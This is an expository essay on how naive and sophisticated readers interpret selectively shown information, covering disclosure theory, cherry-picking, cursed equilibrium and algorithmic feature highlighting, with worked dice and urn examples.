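# Naive and Sophisticated Readers of Selected Information, and What to Show Them

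## Two ways to read information that someone else selected

Selected information is the part of a larger body of information that someone else has chosen to show. A job applicant decides what goes into a CV, an editor decides which of the day's events to print, and hospital software may pick out the few entries in a patient's file that a doctor sees first. Even if every item shown is true, the overall picture can be false, because the missing items may differ systematically from those shown. How much this misleads people depends on whether they allow for the selection, and so does what they should be shown.

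The complete set of facts in a given instance is the *case*, written x below. The *sender* chooses which part of it to show, and may be a person, a firm or an algorithm; a sender who wants the reader to judge correctly is a *designer*. The sender follows a *selection rule*, which lays down for every possible case which part to show. The *reader* sees that part and acts on it. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, who study software that picks out a few features of a case for a person to look at, distinguish two kinds of reader. A *naive* reader updates on the values she sees and treats the choice of those values as uninformative. A *sophisticated* reader updates on the values and also on the fact that the rule selected them. As conditional probabilities, their beliefs about the case are:

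- naive: P(x | values shown)
- sophisticated: P(x | values shown, and the rule chose to show them)

Any failure to allow for how the visible information was chosen is *selection neglect*.

Both readers start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they gave to each case before seeing anything. The sophisticated reader's belief follows from the naive reader's by Bayes' rule. For each case that fits the visible values, the sophisticated reader multiplies the naive probability by the chance that the selection rule would have produced this display in that case, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This calculation requires knowing the selection rule, which the naive reader doesn't need to know.

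### One die out of two

A friend rolls a red die and a blue die behind a screen and names only the higher one, tossing a coin if they tie. He reports that the red die shows 5. What is the total?

| Blue die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive probability | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Chance that the friend names the red die | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sophisticated probability | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

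The naive reader assumes the blue die averages 3.5 and expects a total of 8.5. The sophisticated reader reasons that a blue 6 would have kept the red die out of the report, and that a blue 5 would have done so half the time. She therefore expects the blue die to average 25/9, or about 2.8, and the total to average about 7.8.

The two readers disagree only because the friend's chance of naming the red die varies with the blue one. If he had decided beforehand to report the red die, or tossed a coin to choose which die to name, that chance would be the same in every column and both readers would expect 8.5. The report would then be equally likely in every case it leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) use this condition to identify when a reader can safely ignore the rule, and show that it holds rather rarely.

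A third reader, the *visible-only* reader, does worse than either. She judges as if the unseen items did not exist, so she takes 5 as the average of the dice and expects a total of 10. The naive reader remembers the blue die and estimates it as she would any ordinary die. Her only mistake is about why it is hidden. The visible-only reader makes a further mistake that is unrelated to selection. She would still answer 10 if the friend had chosen at random which die to show, although the right answer would then be 8.5.

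*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) models the range between these two kinds of naivety. Its reader fills each empty slot with a fixed benchmark value, without considering why the slot is empty, and gives that value some fraction of the weight of a visible item. If the benchmark for the missing die is 3.5, a weight of zero gives the visible-only answer of 10, a weight of one half gives 9, and full weight gives the naive 8.5.

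The distance from naive to sophisticated needs a scale of its own. The *degree of naivety*, written χ, runs from 0 for a sophisticated reader to 1 for a fully naive one, and places a belief between the two benchmarks:

belief = (1 − χ) × sophisticated belief + χ × naive belief

A reader with χ = 0.5 who sees the friend's report would expect a total of about 8.1. The idea comes from *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005), which explains why people overbid in auctions and buy bad goods. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. In the paper's used-car example, the price is $1,000 and the car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing, or a good car, worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the owner of a lemon will agree to sell, so a sophisticated buyer declines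 to buy, while a fully naive one still values the car at $1,500. A partly naive buyer values it at $1,500 × χ, which is too high, but she makes the mistake of buying it only if χ exceeds two thirds.

An estimate of χ is hard to interpret without knowing which belief is assigned a value of 1. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, assigns 1 to the visible-only reader, so the naive answer of 8.5 would score only about 0.33.

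### What correct sophistication is worth

We compare the readers by *squared loss*, the square of the distance between the guess and the truth, so an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1. A reader minimizes her expected loss by guessing the mean of her belief, which is why the answers above are averages. Any other guess raises her expected loss by the square of its distance from that mean.

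When the friend reports a red 5, the sophisticated reader's expected loss is 1.73. The naive guess is 0.72 higher than the sophisticated reader's, which raises the expected loss by 0.52 to 2.25. The visible-only guess is 2.22 higher than the sophisticated reader's, and its expected loss is 6.67.

The ordering of the first two readers also holds outside this report. Suppose the sophisticated reader knows both the prior and the rule. Let T be the quantity to guess, v a display, s(v) the sophisticated guess and n(v) the naive one.

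1. Given v and the fact that the rule chose it, s(v) has the smallest expected loss of all possible guesses.
2. The naive guess n(v) depends only on v, which the sophisticated reader also sees. It is therefore one of the guesses open to her, and the expected loss of s(v) cannot exceed that of n(v).
3. This holds for every display, so it also holds on average over all the displays that the rule produces.

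Under squared loss, the sophisticated reader's average advantage equals the average of (s(v) − n(v))², where s(v) is her guess and n(v) is the naive reader's. She does at least as well on average under any other loss function, provided both readers face the same one, because she can always copy the naive guess.

I. J. Good published a theorem with the same logic in 1967, showing that a coherent decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. For a reader of selected information, the free evidence is the sender's choice of what to show. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem back through Leonard Savage's 1954 book to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

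In the dice example, the average loss over all thirty-six possible rolls is 1.52 for the sophisticated reader, 2.92 for the naive reader and 5.83 for the visible-only reader. Someone who heard no report and always guessed 7 would also lose 5.83 on average, so the report helps the first two readers but not the visible-only reader, even though it is true and relevant.

These are averages, so they don't hold in every case. When the friend reports a red 5, the blue die is a 4 or a 5 one time in three, and the naive guess is then closer to the truth.

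### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the reader is right about the rule and the prior, and that the rule doesn't depend on who is reading, but any of these assumptions can be false.

Suppose the friend picked a die at random, but a would-be sophisticated reader believed that he always names the higher one. The correct answer to "red 5" is then 8.5. The naive reader gives this answer, but the would-be sophisticated reader says 7.8. Over all rolls, her average loss is 5.56, hardly better than if she had heard nothing, while the naive reader's is 2.92. In this example, unfounded suspicion adds 2.65 to the loss of a correct reader, more than the 1.40 that naivety adds when the friend does name the higher die.

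Often the reader has no way to learn the selection rule. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which two of three prisoners will die. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names *b*. A naive reader would conclude that *a*'s chance of execution has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. The correct figure depends on how the jailer chooses when both *b* and *c* will die, which the puzzle does not specify. If he picks at random, *a*'s chance remains 2/3. If he names *b* whenever he can, it is 1/2, and if he names *b* only when he must, *a* is certain to die.

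A reader who doesn't know the selection rule can prepare for the worst one. In *Robust Probability Updating*, van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015) treat the rule as chosen by an opponent and look for the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In their example, someone rolls a fair die and reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". A naive reader who hears the first report gives the number 3 a probability of 1/4. If the roller chooses at random whenever both reports would be true, the right probability is 1/6. Under logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, the cautious forecast also gives 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each, and gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each. This protects against both a roller who always prefers the first report and one who always prefers the second.

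Grünwald and Halpern (2014) prove in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that if a reader knows nothing about how messages relate to the truth, her best worst-case policy is to ignore the message and act on her prior. Their example is a doctor who learns a patient's address and knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but has no idea which. Good's theorem offers little help here because it measures the value of evidence by the decision-maker's own probabilities, and hers may be only a convenient guess. Ignoring the message also differs from reading it naively, because a naive reader still updates on the values.

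A reader who is unsure of the selection rule can look naive. If she thinks it equally likely that the friend names the higher die and that he picks one at random, her correct answer to "red 5" is about 8.07. An observer who was sure that the friend names the higher die would assign her a degree of naivety of 0.4, although she has made no mistake in reasoning.

The size of the pool raises a similar problem. If the blue die had rolled under the sofa and the friend had seen only the red one, he would have had nothing to choose between, and 8.5 would be right again. The problem is worse when the sender can stay silent, because he may be hiding something or may have nothing to tell. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, for a given disclosure threshold, silence looks worse when the reader thinks the sender is more likely to have information. Suppose a friend may or may not have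 seen a single die, and reports it only if it shows 4 or more. If he sees the die half the time, its average value when he is silent is 3. A reader who believes he sees it nine times in ten will infer an average of about 2.3.

A wrong model of the world does similar damage even when the reader knows the rule. Guo and Spiess simulated readers of data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, using a Gaussian model of how housing features vary together. When an algorithm showed one feature per house, a reader who allowed for selection had a loss of 0.44 and a naive reader had a loss of 0.39, on a scale where a reader who sees nothing has a loss of 1. On artificial houses drawn from the model, the naive reader had the higher loss. Guo and Spiess attribute the result on real houses mainly to the model's poor fit, which matters more to a reader who draws more conclusions from the model.

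The remaining assumption is that the rule stays fixed, but a sender with a stake in the reader's guess has reason to change it. Suppose the friend wants the guess to be as high as possible. A naive reader adds 3.5 to whatever he reports, so he names the higher die, and her guesses average 7.97 when the true average is 7. He cannot raise the average guess of a sophisticated reader who knows his rule, because it is 7 under every rule. If his second aim is to leave her as uninformed as possible, he can switch to naming the die closer to 3.5. Her average loss is then 4.25, compared with 2.92 for the naive reader who faces the higher-die rule. This is consistent with the theorem, since a naive reader would also lose 4.25 under the new rule. The sophisticated reader does worse here because the friend knows she is sophisticated and chooses a different rule for her.

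Cao and Sun find the same kind of adjustment by two advocates who want to push a reader's judgment in opposite directions. If the reader ignores empty slots, each advocate reveals the items on his side of her current judgment. If she fills the slots with a benchmark at full weight, each reveals the items on his side of the benchmark instead.

Who gains from such adjustment depends on the reader's error. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that, for one simple linear form of bias, persuasion never leaves the reader worse off than he would be with no information. It also gives examples in which knowing the bias helps the sender and others in which it hurts her. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), the reader is wrong about how often his interests and the sender's coincide. If he overestimates this, the sender can mislead him more often. If he underestimates it, the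 sender has to be more truthful to persuade him at all, which leaves him better off than if his belief were correct.

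## Theory of a sender who wants to persuade

A sender who wants to push the reader's guess in one direction, but cannot lie, has two tools. He can conceal, showing less than he could, or cherry-pick, filling the available space with the most favourable items from a larger pool. Economic theory begins with the result that concealment should fail against sophisticated readers.

### Why silence should not pay

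Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may not lie, but he may say nothing or something vague. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number that fits what he says, he does best to state the true number.

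The same reasoning applies in rounds when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows his quality, can prove it at no cost and wants the guess about it to be as high as possible.

1. If every seller stayed silent, readers would guess 1/2. Sellers above 1/2 would then gain by disclosing.
2. Once they disclose, the silent sellers average 1/4, so readers lower their guess to 1/4 and sellers above 1/4 disclose too.
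3. The guess falls to 1/8, then to 1/16, and so on. Only a seller of quality 0 has nothing to gain from speaking.

This is unraveling. At the end of it readers know every seller's quality, and their expected loss is zero.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result without the rounds. The proof concerns an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only his own behaviour. A salesman can always prove exactly what he knows, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer with an estimate of the product's quality at least as high as the truth. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must also be right on average. Since his estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can never be too high either, so they are always correct.

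Grossman disagrees with people who think the law must force sellers to disclose facts that cost nothing to reveal. He argues that even a monopolist selling a new product to first-time customers will disclose these facts voluntarily, as long as buyers can check them afterwards. Buyers can check the weight of a diamond, but not a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Where buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether a product breaks down, Grossman shows that the seller will offer a full warranty instead, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality.

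### What naive readers change

Both versions of the argument need readers who take a seller's silence as a bad sign. Suppose a share s of readers are naive. They accept whatever a seller proves, but still guess 1/2 when he is silent. The other readers are sophisticated. Sellers want to maximize the average guess across all readers.

Let c be the quality below which sellers stay silent. Silent sellers then average c/2, which is what the sophisticated readers guess. The average guess after silence is

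s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × c/2

A seller exactly at the cutoff gets c if he discloses, and he must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Setting the two equal gives

c = s/2 + (1 − s)c/2, and therefore c = s/(1 + s)

When half the readers are naive, the cutoff is 1/3. Over successive rounds, the average guess after silence falls from 1/2 to 3/8, then to 11/32, and eventually settles at 1/3, so the worst third of sellers have no reason to speak.

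The losses follow from the cutoff. The seller discloses with probability 2/3, in which case nobody makes an error. Otherwise he is silent, and his quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1/3.

- The sophisticated reader guesses 1/6. Her expected squared error is the variance of quality among silent sellers, (1/3)²/12 = 1/108. Multiplied by the 1/3 chance of silence, this gives a loss of 1/324.
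- The naive reader guesses 1/2, which is 1/3 too high on average. Her expected squared error is 1/108 + (1/3)² = 13/108, and her loss is 13/324.

The sophisticated reader makes no mistake here, but she loses information because other readers are naive. She knows that silent sellers average 1/6 but cannot tell which of them she is facing. If all readers were sophisticated, each of these sellers would have told her. This does not contradict the theorem that a correct sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one facing the same selection rule, because the naive readers change the rule for everyone.

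The protection in the other direction is weaker than one might hope:

| Share of naive readers | Sellers stay silent below | Loss of a naive reader | Loss of a sophisticated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.010 |

The top and bottom rows each have only one type of reader, so the loss shown for the other type is what a single such reader would lose, without affecting what sellers do. If all other readers are sophisticated, a naive reader loses almost nothing. But when one reader in ten is naive, a naive reader loses nearly half of what she would lose if everyone were naive. Few sellers are silent in that case, but those who are have very low quality, and she assumes their quality is average.

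### Cursed readers and mixed crowds

Instead of dividing readers into two camps, a theorist can make every reader partly naive. The *cursed equilibrium* of Eyster and Rabin, from which the degree of naivety χ comes, does this for games in which players hold private information. It takes its name from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to be the bidders who overestimated the prize. Each player believes that the chance of another player taking an action, given what that player knows, is

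(1 − χ) × the true chance for someone with that knowledge + χ × the average chance over everyone

In a cursed equilibrium all players choose their best action under beliefs of this form. Setting χ to zero gives the standard equilibrium.

Among the sellers with a cutoff of 1/3, a third are silent. A seller of quality 0.2 is always silent, and a seller of quality 0.8 never is. A reader with χ = 1/2 believes that the seller of quality 0.2 stays silent with probability 2/3 and the seller of quality 0.8 with probability 1/6. She recognizes that silence is worse news than disclosure but underestimates how much worse. Applying Bayes' rule to her mistaken probabilities gives exactly the weighted average that defines the degree of naivety, with the prior as the naive belief after silence.

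Taken literally, the definition would also make a cursed reader discount a proven fact, because proving it is one of the seller's actions. In the calculation here, she instead accepts whatever a disclosure proves and errs only in how she interprets the seller's silence.

If all readers share the same χ, their guess after silence is (1 − χ)c/2 + χ/2. This is the earlier equation with χ in place of s, so the cutoff is χ/(1 + χ). Readers who are all half naive (χ = 1/2) therefore produce the same cutoff of 1/3 as an even mixture of fully naive and fully sophisticated readers, but their average loss is smaller. Half-naive readers all guess 1/3 after silence, which is 1/6 too high on average, and each loses 1/3 × (1/108 + 1/36) = 1/81. The average loss in the mixture is (13/324 + 1/324)/2 = 7/324, or 75 per cent more. The average guess is the same in both groups, but under squared loss, one large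 error adds more to the total than two errors of half the size.

An economist who observes only which sellers disclose cannot tell the two crowds apart, so she cannot work out how much harm silence does. She needs the readers' individual guesses, which some laboratory experiments record. Eyster and Rabin found that a single positive value of χ fits a broad range of experimental data better than χ = 0 does. That supports the view that people underestimate selection, but a good fit for one average χ does not show that each person has that value.

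Later theorists have revised the concept for situations that unfold over time. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends it to games with several stages. In Cohen and Li (2022), players ignore information contained in hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they have observed. This distinction could affect whether a buyer learns from a seller's silence. She could draw an inference if she has just observed it, but might not if she must name a price before she knows whether he will speak, because she would then have to reason about a hypothetical silence.

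### Cherry-picking from a larger pool

Readers can notice when a sender says nothing, but a sender who has ten pieces of evidence and room for one can fill the space and still mislead. Milgrom also analysed this case, using a salesman who has N observations and a buyer who can take in only k of them. He proves that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that every observation she doesn't see is no better than the worst one she sees.

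Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, 2026) adapt the model to a game with urns, which they also ran as an experiment. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender knows the colour and draws N balls from the urn, putting each back before the next draw. He may show the reader up to K of them, and he wants the reader to believe the urn is red. Both know N and K.

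| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Suppose the sender shows one ball, an A. If he drew only that ball, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If he drew ten and picked the best, an A means only that at least one of the ten was an A. The chance of this is 1 − 0.55¹⁰ = 0.997 for the red urn and 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.651 for the yellow one, so the correct belief in red is 0.997/(0.997 + 0.651), or 0.60. With fifty draws, even the yellow urn yields at least one A more than 99 times in 100, and the correct belief drops to 0.50. The naive reader treats the ball as a random draw and puts the probability of red at 0.82 however many balls the sender drew.

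| Ball shown | Naive belief in red | Sophisticated, N = 1 | Sophisticated, N = 10 | Sophisticated, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the second row of beliefs, the naive reader treats the B as mild evidence for red, which it would be if it had been picked at random. But a sender who had ten balls and could find nothing better than a B almost certainly drew them from the yellow urn, so the naive reader is wrong about the direction of the evidence as well as its strength.

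Showing more balls helps the sophisticated reader, but only a little if the sender chooses them from a large enough pool. A naive reader who sees three As would believe that the urn is red with probability 0.99. The correct probability is 0.93 if the sender chose them from ten balls and 0.53 if from fifty.

The two tools also call for different rules. When K equals N, the sender can only conceal, and a law requiring him to show K balls solves the problem. When N is much larger than K, he almost always has at least K good balls and would show K of them anyway, so the law has no effect.

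### Why only a naive reader's average belief can move

Milgrom's proof used the fact that a sophisticated reader is right on average. In the urn game, her belief in red, averaged over all the balls that the sender might show, equals the prior of 0.5 whatever rule he uses to choose them. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of each display times her belief after seeing it is the probability that the urn is red *and* the sender makes that display. Adding these products over all displays gives the prior probability that the urn is red.

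With ten draws, for example, the sender shows an A about 82 per cent of the time, which raises the reader's belief to 0.60. The rest of the time, the reader's belief falls almost to zero. The average belief stays the same because the frequent small rises exactly offset the rare large falls.

The naive reader's beliefs would also average out to her prior if each ball appeared as often as she expects. She treats the ball she sees as a random draw, which would be an A only 27.5 per cent of the time, but the sender shows an A three times as often. Her beliefs therefore average about 0.77 when weighted by how often each ball actually appears. With fifty draws the average reaches 0.82, the highest belief that a single ball can produce in her.

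A sender can persuade a sophisticated reader even though he cannot change her average belief, because he may care more about what she does than about what she believes. Suppose she bets on red whenever she is at least 60 per cent sure. If the sender draws one ball and shows it, she bets only after an A, which happens 27.5 per cent of the time. If he shows the best of ten, an A still leaves her just above 60 per cent sure, and she now bets 82 per cent of the time. He gains by often moving her belief just past 60 per cent. Economists call the design of such rules for what to show Bayesian persuasion. With a naive reader, the sender can do this and also raise her average belief.

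How far the sender can raise the reader's belief depends on how much information each item carries. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) study a person who chooses which of his attributes to reveal to an evaluator, who treats them as if nobody had selected them. They note that the evaluator's average belief will generally differ from the prior, but prove that the person's expected gain from choosing shrinks towards zero as the number of attributes grows, even if he always reveals the ones that serve him best. Their result assumes that he doesn't know in advance which of the less usual attributes matter, and that the outcome doesn't become more predictable as attributes are added. Adding attributes then spreads a fixed amount of information more thinly, so no small set carries much of it. Iakovlev and Liang also note that the expected gain need not vanish when the relevant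 attributes are few enough to reveal in full. In the urn game, by contrast, each extra ball is as informative as the last, so a larger pool strengthens the sender.

### When selection helps a reader who expects it

A sophisticated reader is often better off seeing a ball chosen by someone who wants to persuade her than a random ball. The next table gives the expected squared loss in the urn game when the sender shows the best of N balls. The truth counts as 1 for red and 0 for yellow, and a reader who sees nothing has an expected loss of 0.25.

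| Balls drawn | Sophisticated reader | Naive reader | Naive reader's average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.287 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.249 | 0.350 | 0.82 |

When the sender shows the best of four drawn balls, the sophisticated reader does better than with a random ball, and the naive reader does worse. When the sender shows the best of ten, the naive reader would do better seeing nothing.

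Farina and colleagues explain the sophisticated reader's results by two opposing effects of a larger pool. A sender with a yellow urn finds an A more often and can imitate a sender with a red one, which makes an A less informative. However, showing a poor ball reveals more, because the sender had more chances to find a better one. The second effect can be stronger in small pools, but in very large ones the first is always stronger in this game, since no letter ranks above A and nearly every sender can show one. According to Farina and colleagues, Fishman and Hagerty showed in 1990 that when evidence is simply good or bad, a larger pool can make the best item either more or less informative. When the sender shows three balls, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and a sophisticated reader's belief rises from 0.70 with three draws to 0.85 with ten, then drops to 0.24 with fifty.

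Selection has a different effect when the evidence has no top mark. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) consider an evaluator who sees one number, the true value plus random noise, and must accept or reject a proposal. The sender shows her the highest of k such numbers. If she knows k, she can subtract the average boost this gives, so the boost does her no harm. The effect on her depends instead on how much the highest number varies from one occasion to the next.

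If noise has a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of ten draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a random draw, so selection makes the evidence more precise. For exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the best draw's standard deviation is 1.24 times that of a random draw, so selection makes the evidence less precise. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selection the reader expects reduces the spread everywhere exactly when −log(−log F) is convex (curves upwards), where F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x. This function is convex for normal and logistic noise and concave for exponential noise. With normal noise, a reader would eventually learn the truth from the best draw alone as the pool of draws grew, although extremely slowly.

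Many distributions fall between these cases, and for them selection can help or hurt, depending on which mistake the evaluator is more concerned about. With uniform noise, selection helps an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad proposals and hurts one who mainly wants to avoid rejecting good ones.

Even an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection may be no worse off. Suppose that the noise is symmetric, that good and bad proposals are equally likely, and that accepting a bad one does as much harm as rejecting a good one. If she sees a random number, she makes each mistake with probability a. If the sender secretly shows her the higher of two numbers, she accepts a bad proposal with probability 1 − (1 − a)² and rejects a good one with probability a². These still add up to 2a. If a is 20 per cent, her false acceptances rise to 36 per cent and her false rejections fall to 4 per cent.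 But if the sender shows her the highest of three numbers, the total rises from 40 to 49.6 per cent, and she is worse off.

What the sender selects on also matters. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen compare three ways a researcher might manipulate a medical trial when the evaluator anticipates the manipulation. He can run the trial at the site where the treatment works best, give the treatment to the healthier patient, or run trials at two sites and report the better result. In their simplest model, an evaluator who sets a high bar for approval loses from the choice of site and selective reporting, but gains from the choice of patient.

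The reason is that a patient's health is noise, while the effect at a site is part of what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose a patient scores one point if healthy and another if the treatment works at that site, each with probability 1/2. A score of 2 proves that the treatment works there. The probability of that score is 1/4 if the researcher treats a random patient. It rises to 3/8 if he checks one patient and switches to another when the first is unhealthy, and the score is still proof that the treatment works there. Choosing the site also produces more high scores, but a high score from a hand-picked site is weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

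### Competition between senders

A sender's opponent can also protect a naive reader. Suppose the earlier seller, whose quality lies between 0 and 1, faces a rival who also knows the quality, can also prove it, and wants the reader's guess to be low. A naive reader guesses 1/2 if both are silent, so the seller proves the quality when it is above 1/2 and the rival proves it when it is below. The reader always learns the truth without inferring anything from silence. Milgrom and Roberts developed this argument in 1986. It works whenever, for each mistaken guess, someone knows the truth, can prove it, and gains from correcting the reader.

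The condition requires more than competition. Firms that sell different products may each hide their own below-average quality, and firms that share a defect may all prefer that nobody hears of it. A rival who cannot verify the seller's facts does not help either.

Limited space weakens the protection but does not remove it. Suppose two senders see the same ten balls, and one shows the ball most favourable to red while the other shows the ball most favourable to yellow. A naive reader who treats the pair as two random draws has an expected loss of 0.179, compared with 0.287 when she hears only from the first sender. A sophisticated reader's expected loss is 0.165. Most of the gap between the two readers closes because the display is usually an A and a D, which the naive reader correctly takes to cancel out. Her average belief also returns to exactly 0.5, because the urns mirror each other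 and the senders have equal access to the balls. If one sender had a larger pool, her average would tilt towards that sender's side again.

### Evidence at face value in court

Courtrooms, which have competing senders, also show how a reader can be misled without being naive. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, separate two things that a jury can learn when a defendant produces a document. The *face-value signal* is what the jury can infer about the case from the document's existence. The *litigant-type signal* is what it can infer about the defendant's private knowledge, such as whether he did it, from his decision to produce the document. A naive jury would use only the face-value signal. Bull and Watson's jury is fully rational and uses both, but the litigant-type signal can mislead it.

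In their example, a video shows the defendant at a stadium 20 miles from a robbery, 40 minutes before it took place. Suppose that such a video exists for 60 per cent of innocent defendants and 40 per cent of guilty ones, that the two kinds of defendant are equally common, and that the court would find an existing video half the time anyway. If everyone who has the video shows it, the jury should put the probability of innocence at 0.60. But the jury might think that only guilty defendants volunteer it, as part of a prepared alibi. Then the video lowers the probability to 0.43, and an innocent defendant who expects this reading is right to keep it back. Or the jury might think that only innocent defendants volunteer it, which raises the probability to 0.75. Neither view would survive if every defendant knew of it, because both kinds would keep the video back under the first and volunteer it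 under the second. But a rational jury can hold either view if it supposes that innocent and guilty defendants expect different readings, and nothing ensures that the jury's expectations match the defendants'. If only the guilty volunteer the video while the jury believes that only the innocent do, the jury will put the probability of innocence at 0.75 when it should be 0.43.

Stronger evidence removes the ambiguity. If the video existed for 90 per cent of innocent defendants and 10 per cent of guilty ones, even the most suspicious jury would put the probability of innocence at 0.82. Every defendant who had the video would want to show it, and the jury could safely take it at face value.

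Bull and Watson conclude that a court worried about the worst case should exclude evidence when the litigant-type signal could outweigh the evidence's face value. They see this as a rationale for Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which allows judges to keep relevant evidence from a jury if it is too likely to mislead. The worst case depends on a jury that tries to infer the defendant's motives. If everyone knew that the jury took the weaker video at face value, all defendants who had it would show it, and the face-value reading would be correct. It is rare for naivety to make its own assumption true in this way, and the jury would still go wrong if it drew no conclusion when no video appeared.

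### Attributes the reader has never heard of

Unraveling also fails when readers don't know that there is anything to disclose. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F. A diner can wonder why a restaurant's window has no grade only if they know that the grades exist.

When the sender stays silent, this *unaware* reader behaves like a naive one, since both keep the belief they started with. But the naive reader knows that the grade exists, has a prior over it and could in principle work out why it is missing, while the unaware reader can't do this because they don't know there is a grade. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, credit Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) with the general result that unraveling breaks down when a reader may be unaware of some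 dimension on which the sender could disclose.

Naive and unaware readers respond differently once a sender discloses a grade. A naive reader knows the scale and updates correctly on the grade itself. An unaware reader learns from the grade that a scale exists and must guess how it works. In Halpern and Piermont's example, a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the diner, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so she would pay 7/4 without further information. A middling restaurant's meal is worth 2, and a diner who understood its grade would pay 2. If she instead thinks the grade covers both of the lower levels, as in a pass-fail system, she puts the probability of the lowest level at 2/3 and pays only 4/3. A restaurant that fears this misreading stays silent even though it is better than average, but it would disclose its grade to a naive diner, who knows the scale.

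A warning that silence is suspicious could therefore help a naive reader but would mean little to an unaware one, who first has to learn what is missing. Halpern and Piermont allow for a reader who suspects there are things she has never thought of, but she cannot connect this general unease to a particular sender's silence.

Whether a sender tells a reader about possibilities she is unaware of depends on how the news makes him look. Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who hires a contractor and does not realize how high, or how low, a contractor's costs can be. If she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor who has them will tell her, because otherwise her offers would be too low for him to accept. When there are three cost levels, contractors with lower costs also want her to know, since they look good by comparison. If she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her,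 because the news would make all of them look expensive. Even the low-cost contractors stay silent, since they profit from offers designed for contractors with higher costs.

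## Theory of a designer who wants to help

A sender who wants the reader to judge correctly has no motive to conceal or cherry-pick, but must still choose what to show when there isn't room for everything. The best choice depends on how the reader will interpret the selection. Guo and Spiess study this choice, which they call *highlighting*.

### The highlighting model

Each case has a number of features. The designer sets up an algorithm that sees them all and can show the reader at most k, each with its name and true value. It may pick different features for different cases. The reader knows how common each combination of feature values is, sees the display and makes her guess. She and the designer both want her expected loss to be small. In most of the examples below, she has to guess every feature of the case, and her loss is the sum of her squared errors, to which the features she sees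 add nothing.

Designing for a naive reader is simple in principle, because her guess after seeing a display does not depend on the selection rule. For each case, the algorithm can work out what she would guess after each possible display and choose the one that brings her closest to the truth. For a sophisticated reader, the designer has to consider all the cases together, because if the algorithm starts to use a display in one more case, she will interpret that display differently in every case where it already appears.

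Suppose the friend with two dice now wants to help the reader guess the total. A naive reader adds 3.5 to the die he names, so her error is the distance between the other die and 3.5. He should therefore name the die further from 3.5. This cuts her average loss to 1.58, from 2.92 when he names the higher die. If he tosses a coin to settle ties, a sophisticated reader also has an average loss of 1.58, because the hidden die is as likely to be above 3.5 as below it.

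The designer can do better for the sophisticated reader. In 12 of the 36 possible rolls, the two dice are equally far from 3.5, and the naive reader's loss is the same whichever die he names. Suppose that in those rolls he names the red die if the numbers match and the blue die if they differ. A sophisticated reader who hears "red 5" then knows that the blue die shows 3, 4 or 5, and guesses 4. Her average loss falls to 1.33, while the naive reader's stays at 1.58.

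### A choice of feature that works as a code

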